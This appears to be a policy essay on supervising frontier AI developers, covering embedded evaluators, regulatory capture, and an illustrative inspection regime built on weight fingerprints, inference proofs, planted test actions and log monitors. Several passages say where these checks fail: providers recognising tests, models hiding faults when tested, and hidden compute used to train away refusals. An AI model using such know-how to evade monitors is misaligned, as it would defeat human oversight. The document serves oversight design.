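Supervisors might not have to work in the company's office. A nuclear inspector needs to see pipes and pumps, but most evidence about an AI model is in files that supervisors can read elsewhere. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) stations examiners at large banks, while British bank regulators tend not to. Being on site would matter more for work with a model's weights, which a company can protect better on its own premises. Supervisors who never visit would also miss casual conversations in which an employee might mention a problem.

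The case for continuous supervision is that a company's risks can change quickly between releases, particularly when it uses a new model internally to build the next one. Continuous supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents could be very harmful and there are few companies to watch. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions, with perhaps three to six American companies at the frontier.

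The comparison with banks and nuclear plants is limited because AI has no equivalent agreed measures of risk. Bank supervisors can use measures such as the amount a bank could lose on a bad day, and nuclear regulators can use core damage frequency. Supporters of continuous supervision argue that without such measures, AI needs flexible supervisors even more than it needs detailed rules. They may be right, but a supervisor who relies on judgement can also be lenient without anyone noticing.

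If more companies reach the frontier, a regulator could use tiered auditing to limit the cost. A smaller developer might get a two-week review of its documents and test results. Auditors would have continuous access to the companies with the most capable models, and would also run checks designed to catch deliberate deception.

### Third parties and private verifiers

The policy writer Leicht agrees that someone should be inside the companies all the time, but not the government. He argues that federal agencies lack the expertise and are fighting over who controls AI policy, so expertise built in one agency could go to waste if another won. Independent evaluators already know the companies' staff and culture. He also thinks putting government officials inside private companies would be too intrusive.

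In Leicht's plan, a few evaluators would read internal messages and logs, talk to executives, and alert the government if they saw an imminent danger. They could not give the company orders, so officials would decide what it had to do. For now, officials would enforce their decisions by phoning the company and relying on its fear of what the White House might do if it refused. Leicht calls this objectionable and would prefer a law, but he doubts that Congress will pass one in time.

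That arrangement could start quickly, but a company would have no published rule to comply with and no clear way to appeal. A resident inspector's powers don't depend on who is working in the White House.

Other proposals would write private evaluation into law by having states license private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to check developers against safety standards. Leicht writes that a few states, including California, have adopted this approach. Developers might have volunteered for such checks under an earlier California bill, SB 813. As introduced in 2025, it would have given a developer certified by one of these bodies a legal defence if someone sued over an injury caused by its model. In Congress, one House bill would have required outside audits. The SAFE AI Act would instead use government evaluators, who would be closer to the NRC's resident inspectors.

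A licensed verifier would at least answer to the state as well as to its client, because the state could withdraw its licence. But if developers can choose among several verifiers, they have a reason to pick the least demanding one.

### The White House accord and the EU's powers

In the United States, companies' main commitment to outside auditing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties for missing either date.

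Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If those aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

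Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that supplies misleading information or refuses access, and to require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. METR had none of these powers at Anthropic. But the Act's provisions on general-purpose models don't station officials inside companies, so the Commission has to know what to ask for. An embedded evaluator might notice a problem that nobody outside would have thought to ask about.

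### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator starts to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. One cause is money, particularly the hope of a well-paid job at one of those companies. Another is friendship from daily contact, which embedding inspectors in a company encourages. The NRC tries to prevent this by limiting how long resident inspectors stay at one plant.

American banking has examples of both. In 2002, the OCC examiner in charge of Riggs Bank left the government for a senior job at the bank, which later paid heavy fines for failing to stop money laundering. Congress responded in 2004 by making senior examiners wait a year after leaving the government before working for a bank they had overseen. In 2009, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had often deferred too much to the banks.

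One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this conflict of interest and had a colleague without one review that person's work. A licensing regime could add a waiting period, like the one in banking, before inspectors can join a company they have inspected. This would make it harder to recruit experts, who may not want to give up the best-paid jobs in their field for a year.

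Leicht suggests rotating evaluators, supporting more organisations, and having the government oversee them. He also expects evaluators to become more adversarial once companies can no longer choose whether to let them in. That is probably right, but supervisors with legal authority don't always use it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they had found.

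### A shortage of inspectors

Putting a team the size of the Federal Reserve's in 2014 inside each of three to six frontier companies would take between 45 and 120 people. METR has about 35 employees, many of whom do other work. Leicht considers METR the closest thing to a complete embedded evaluator and thinks that Apollo Research, another evaluation group, is becoming one. He warns that depending on one organisation would be unreasonable.

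Outside evaluators are receiving more money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

Having several evaluators is useful only if people can compare their results. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that inconsistent methods make this difficult and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights. Banking regulators can train new examiners on established methods, but AI evaluators are still developing theirs, so a government could hire staff fairly quickly and still not have enough people who know how to do the work.

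### Who pays

METR took no cash from either company, but both gave it free use of their models. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth at OpenAI in six days. Gyges argues that this is a form of payment and also traces some of METR's funding, through other organisations, to investors in Anthropic. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Free use for a particular investigation is a fairly mild problem, since the investigators need computation to analyse the data and can't pay their own expenses with the credits. It would be a bigger problem if an evaluator needed free credits for its other research.

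Inspectors paid by the companies they inspect aren't necessarily weak. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the nuclear companies it regulates, but those companies can't choose a different regulator.

Some American banks could do much the same. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being more lenient and relied on fees from the institutions it supervised. Washington Mutual alone provided between 12 and 15 per cent of the agency's revenue. In 2008 that bank's failure became the largest in US history, and two years later Congress abolished the agency. Many things contributed to those failures, but they are a good reason not to let AI developers choose verifiers that depend on them for income. A regulator could instead pool fees from all licensed developers and assign the evaluators itself.

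Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

### Keeping secrets

An evaluator with deep access becomes a target for attackers. According to METR (2026), attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March, and in May they probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. But a company has a legitimate reason to refuse access to an evaluator that can't protect the company's secrets, so a regulator would have to set security requirements for evaluators as well as developers.

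Employees can also keep secrets from evaluators. Banks generally forbid staff to use personal messaging for business, partly so that supervisors can read work messages later. An AI developer could adopt the same rule, although managers could still talk privately in person.

Secrecy towards the public is harder to solve. Bank supervisors see far more than METR does, but they publish less about individual banks. Their ratings are confidential, and a bank may not reveal its own. Silicon Valley Bank's customers therefore could not have known about the 31 warnings until the Federal Reserve released them after the bank failed.

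Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is less flattering than it sounds because examiners have powers that METR lacks, although METR can tell the public things that examiners can't.

American banking law requires the regulator's inspector general to publish an independent review when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund enough money. An AI law could have a similar rule for serious incidents, with the regulator rather than the developer deciding what to redact. It could also require a confidential version with all the evidence, so that a second team of scientists could check the first team's conclusions without publishing anything a competitor could use.

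## A continuing inspection programme for a licensed model

Suppose a developer has held a licence for a model for eight months, and the model has no known problems. It answers 10 million requests a day, and agents built on it carry out another million tasks. No regulator inspects a model like this continuously, but developers and researchers have built some of the tools for such a programme, and advocates have proposed some of the reporting rules. The tolerances, deadlines and grades in this example are illustrations, not official proposals.

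All the evidence for the licence is about one version of the model, so the inspector first has to check whether customers are still using that version.

### Fingerprints and a version register

The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash, a standard software tool. A program reads the whole file of weights and calculates a fingerprint, typically 64 characters long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. If the testers record the fingerprint of the model they assess, an inspector can recalculate it from the file on the developer's servers and compare the two. Reading a 2-terabyte file at 2 gigabytes a second takes about 17 minutes.

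*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes that a deployed model can undergo. Some, such as further training or storing the weights at lower precision, change the fingerprint, but a new system prompt (the standing instructions that the developer gives the model) does not. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. If only the prompt changed, the fingerprint of the weights would have stayed the same in all three incidents.

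The licence could therefore require a version register. Before any change went live, the developer would record a fingerprint of the weights as deployed, the system prompt, the filters and their thresholds, the tools, and who approved the change. The inspector would still not know whether the registered weights had produced a particular answer.

### Noticing a change from outside

An inspector can't identify a model by asking it the same question twice, because models generate text partly at random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that answers can vary even with random sampling turned off.

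Chauvin and colleagues instead send a model the single letter "x", ask for one fragment of text in reply, and record the probabilities the model gave to its most likely options. These probabilities vary a little, so the researchers compare averages over many requests. In experiments on small open models, the method could detect a single step of ordinary further training, but it had difficulty detecting a lighter form of training that changes the weights much less. Checking one service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

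The researchers tracked 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Some of the providers they contacted didn't reply, and the others declined to give details. The method can't show whether a change came from a new model or from new chips or software. It also works only on services that reveal their probabilities, and only 23 per cent of those the researchers reached through the marketplace OpenRouter did. A dishonest provider could recognise the test and send it to the old model. The method is still a very cheap way to detect possible changes, and a licence could require the developer to supply the probabilities.

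### Replaying and proving answers

A stronger check is to repeat the calculation. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that these differences are usually predictable. Someone who knows the weights, the chip type, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests were processed together can reproduce the model's internal numbers exactly. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software added numbers in an order that varied from run to run.

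The inspector can then replay a random sample. If a share p of the developer's records is false, the chance that k samples include at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 0.1 per cent, 3,200 samples give about a 96 per cent chance of detection, whether the developer answered 10 million requests or 10 billion. Detecting a share of 0.01 per cent as reliably takes 32,000 samples. A developer that swapped the model for one customer would probably go undetected. Cankaya tested only Nvidia chips, and the software for predicting results without the original hardware does not yet support the design that most frontier models use.

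Replaying an answer requires the weights, which a developer may refuse to share. FlashProve, a prototype described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), removes the need to hand them over. The developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights. It then attaches a cryptographic proof to each answer, which shows that those weights produced the answer but does not reveal them. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests.

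Proofs still take far more computation than running the model. For Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, they took 70 to 95 times as much chip time, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). One chip proved about 110 fragments of text a second, and each 1,024-fragment request needed a 19-megabyte proof that took 17 seconds to check. At those rates, proving 10 million such requests a day would occupy about 1,080 chips around the clock and produce 190 terabytes of proofs. Proving a monthly sample of 3,200 requests would take one chip a little over eight hours.

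FlashProve can't handle requests longer than 1,024 fragments. Cankaya cites an average of about 6,000 on OpenRouter in late 2025, so many real requests would be too long. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a lighter method that compares compact fingerprints of a model's internal activity.

Whichever method the inspector uses, the developer must not know in advance which answers she will check. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for proof only after receiving the answer. By then, the developer has committed to a record of the calculation, which takes up about a kilobyte per fragment.

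Anthropic's safety roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, reports a separate prototype that checks whether outputs on its working systems come from a specific set of weights. The company also signs all text fragments in its internal traffic, which has caught one rare and harmless glitch. These checks already exist, but Anthropic runs them itself.

Special chips can also certify which program they are running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on verifying AI, notes that this requires trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer, gives limited protection against physical attacks, and doesn't yet suit the largest models. David (in Somerville) (2026) judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that such tools aren't ready to enforce an international treaty. A domestic licence is easier to enforce because the regulator can enter the building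 and fine the company.

Even a perfect match shows only that customers are getting the model that testers assessed, including any flaws the testers missed. A proof about the weights also doesn't show that the safety filter ran. To address this, Anthropic has suggested making the servers run the model only if they receive a signature from the filter.

### Five sample licence conditions

| Condition | Measurement | Tolerance | Response to a breach |
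|---|---|---|---|
| The registered version answers customers | Replay or prove 3,200 random answers a month | The developer explains any mismatch within two working days | It withdraws the unregistered version until testers assess it |
| A filter covers every route to the model | Send 500 harmful test requests a month from ordinary accounts | At most 17 get through, and every route has a filter | It closes an unfiltered route at once, or repairs a weak filter within 14 days |
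| The monitor notices forbidden agent actions | Plant 100 harmless examples a month | The monitor flags at least 60, and a person reads each alert within 24 hours | Agents lose unsupervised internet access until the monitor passes |
| The model cannot attack industrial control systems | Run 20 exercises a quarter, with 100 attempts at each and the latest agent software | The model solves at most one | Only vetted customers keep access until the developer shows that its safeguards are enough |
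| The developer fixes serious faults on time | Read the fault log and retest 20 repairs a month | No serious fault is more than 30 days late, and at most one repair fails | It switches off the affected feature until the repair works |

The limit of 17 allows for chance. Suppose the filter blocked 98 per cent of similar requests when the developer applied for its licence. It would miss 10 of 500 on average, and more than 17 only about once in 70 tests. If its true rate had dropped to 95 per cent, it would miss more than 17 in about 94 per cent of tests. Similarly, a monitor that catches 70 per cent of forbidden actions would flag fewer than 60 of 100 about once in 80 tests.

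These margins work like the allowance for error in a reactor's trip setting, except that nobody has shown that blocking 98 per cent of harmful requests is enough. The inspector could enforce the filter condition fairly without knowing how much it improves safety.

Some breaches would also need to be reported as incidents. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes that a "critical safety incident" should include any theft or malicious modification of a covered model's weights. Under that definition, a mismatch caused by tampering would count even if it hurt nobody.

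### The inspection calendar

| When | Task | Basis | What a clean result leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Read 50 of the monitor's alerts and the developer's decisions on them | Developers already use monitors; the official sample is illustrative | What the monitor missed |
| Daily | Compare the register with hourly checks from outside | Researchers have run such checks | Whether the registered version is safe, and whether the service recognises the checks |
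| Monthly | Test the live service without warning and plant agent actions | Developers run similar tests; official ones are illustrative | How the safeguards handle attacks and actions that the inspectors didn't think of |
| Monthly | Replay or prove a sample of answers | Prototypes exist | Rare swaps and answers missing from the records |
| Monthly | Review overdue fixes and retest repairs | Adapted from NRC practice | Faults that nobody has logged |
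| Quarterly | Interview 12 employees | Adapted from bank supervision | What employees don't know or won't tell |
| Quarterly | Repeat the capability exercises | The tests exist; the schedule is illustrative | What the model could do with better tools or more attempts |
| Quarterly | Read the developer's disclosures and check its computing use | Proposed, or adapted from nuclear safeguards | Errors in the developer's figures, small hidden jobs and undeclared chips |
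| Yearly | Reassess the whole licence | Illustrative | Failures in situations no test represents, and any the model hides when it recognises a test |

For the live tests, inspectors should use ordinary paid accounts that the developer can't link to the regulator. They could also use software to find new attacks. In 24 tests of its biological weapons filters, Anthropic compared its automated attack system with the best human submissions to a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding faults. The system did better in 23 tests and tied in the other, and it took one or two days, while the bounty had taken weeks or months. Inspectors would need their own system, because a developer could train its filter against the attacks that its own system finds.

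The inspector should choose the 12 interviewees herself and talk to each one alone. She might ask them all which known problem worries them most, then look for their answers in the fault log. If four of them name a problem that isn't in the log, the log is incomplete. Interviewing this many people also makes it harder for a manager to guess who raised a problem.

A different team should carry out the yearly reassessment, since the regular inspectors may have grown used to the developer's explanations. The team would write new tests, pay outsiders to attack the safeguards, and reopen the risk report. It would also review the tolerances, because a filter that blocks 98 per cent of attempts might no longer be acceptable if attackers had learned to make 100 times as many.

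### A million logs a day

The agents' million daily tasks produce a million logs. Suppose 10 contain something serious, such as an agent copying a customer's passwords. The monitor catches 70 per cent of serious cases and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest:

10 × 0.7 = 7 real alerts

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Only about one alert in 144 is real. If a person needs five minutes to judge each alert, the day's 1,007 alerts take 84 hours. Investigating the seven real ones for four hours each adds 28 hours, bringing the daily total to 112. If each person can read carefully for six hours a day, the developer needs 19 people every day, or about 26 employees to cover weekends. Five minutes is optimistic unless the monitor points to the suspicious passage, because some agents' logs would take days to read.

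A second AI model could sort the alerts first. If it dismissed 90 per cent of the false alerts but also 10 per cent of the real ones, about 106 would remain, and the work would fall to roughly 34 hours a day. Eight employees could handle that, but the developer would then find 6.3 of the 10 serious cases on average instead of seven. The licence should state whether the tolerance applies to the monitor alone or to the whole process, since a developer could otherwise pass the test with a good monitor and then dismiss real cases during sorting.

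The inspector spends about four hours on her 50 alerts, which include a real one roughly every three days. That is enough to judge whether the developer's staff dismiss alerts too readily. Reading unflagged logs at random would be nearly useless for finding the three cases the monitor missed. At 100 logs a day, she would find one about every nine years, and by the 3/n rule, a full year without finding one would be compatible with about 80 missed cases a day. She learns far more from the planted actions, provided that they resemble the real ones.

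The daily work, including the register, might take an inspector six hours a day, or 1,500 hours over 250 working days. Monthly tasks would add 960 hours at 80 hours a month, and quarterly tasks would add 800 at 200 hours a quarter. The yearly reassessment would add 1,440 if six people worked on it for six weeks. The total is 4,700 hours, nearly four times what the NRC now plans for baseline inspections at a nuclear site. Three or four inspectors could do this work in a year, but investigating a serious breach would take more time.

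### Quarterly filings and nuclear safeguards

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes quarterly disclosures modelled on the reports that listed American companies file. Developers would report how far they had automated AI research, using auditable figures such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of the resulting outputs that people examined. They would have to report any material change within four business days of discovering it. The filings would be confidential, and no developer would face a penalty solely for a truthful disclosure.

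A model can speed up dangerous research inside the company while every customer-facing safeguard works. Quarterly reports on internal use would cover this risk, which the five licence conditions leave out, but they could miss a filter that fails and recovers between filings. The share of outputs that people examine is also only a proxy for careful review, since a reviewer who approves 500 an hour raises it faster than one who reads carefully. ARI would therefore also make developers report whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge the work.

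Nuclear safeguards offer ways to check such declarations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses them to check that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, a separate job from the NRC's safety inspections. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools. The agency compares what a country declares with what inspectors find and what appears in open sources such as news reports and scientific papers.

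An AI inspector could compare her sources in the same way. Suppose outside researchers notice a change in the model's probabilities on 3 March, but the register has no entry and the monthly replay finds no mismatch. The developer may have installed new chips and forgotten to record them, or it may have used a different model for so few requests that none appeared in the sample. With only one of the three sources, the inspector would not have known to ask which had happened.

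The IAEA also checks whether a plant can account for all its material. If a plant starts with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 550. If inspectors find 548, they have to decide whether measurement error explains the missing two kilograms.

A developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it declares 40 million for serving customers, 20 million for training, five million for its own agents, and five million for idle time and repairs, two million are unaccounted for. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, those hours are enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3 per cent of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. Hiding a training run that reached the threshold would take nearly three years at this rate. But two million chip-hours would be more than enough for a short round of further training that removed the model's refusals.

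The comparison with uranium also fails for model weights, because someone can copy the file without reducing the original stock. Krawec thinks hardware inventories would be hard to introduce internationally because no central body has the power to demand them. A national licence could provide that power for chips inside the country. The AViD workshop summary describes early work on using chips' power consumption to tell broadly what they are doing, which could help check the declared figures.

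### Grading a fault without a core damage frequency

The NRC can assign a colour to a broken pump because it can estimate the added risk of core damage. An AI inspector could instead ask what harm the failed protection was meant to prevent and how many other protections remained. The international scale for nuclear events uses a similar idea when an event harms nobody. This illustrative version has four grades:

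| Harm the failed protection guards against | Two or more protections left | One left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited and reversible | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Serious for some people | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Many deaths | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A remaining protection counts only if it passed a test in the past month and works before the harm occurs. The grade rises by one, up to a maximum of four, if the fault lasted more than 30 days or affected more than a million requests. For grade 1, the developer fixes the fault under normal inspection. Grade 2 brings an extra inspection, and grade 3 restricts the affected feature until an inspector has retested it. For grade 4, the regulator suspends the service. The emergency orders ARI proposes would suit grade 4, since they take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them.

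Suppose a filter against biological weapons requests was off for some customers for 30 days, during which they sent 200,000 requests. The potential harm is that many people could have died. The model's own refusals were still working and had passed that month's test. The monitor doesn't count as a remaining protection because it reads conversations only after the model has answered. That left one protection, so the fault is grade 3.

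The developer objects that all the affected customers were drug companies whose identities it had checked. If the inspectors count those checks as a second protection, the grade falls to 2. Another inspector points out that the developer trained the filter and the refusals on the same examples, so a trick that beats one may beat both. If the inspectors count neither the refusals nor the identity checks, the grade rises to 4. The same fault could therefore lead to anything from an extra inspection to a suspension, depending on which protections the inspectors count.

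The inspectors can partly settle this with a test. They take 100 harmful requests that have got past the filter before and send them to the model with the filter off. If the model refuses 90, its refusals provide real extra protection, but if it refuses only 10, the inspectors should not count them as extra protection. The identity checks are harder to test because their value depends on how easily a criminal could get a job at one of those companies or steal a password.

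Before using the grades, the regulator could have two inspectors separately grade the same 30 past faults, then compare the results. If the inspectors often disagreed, the definitions would need work. Close agreement would show that inspectors apply the scale consistently, but not that a grade 3 fault is more dangerous than a grade 2.
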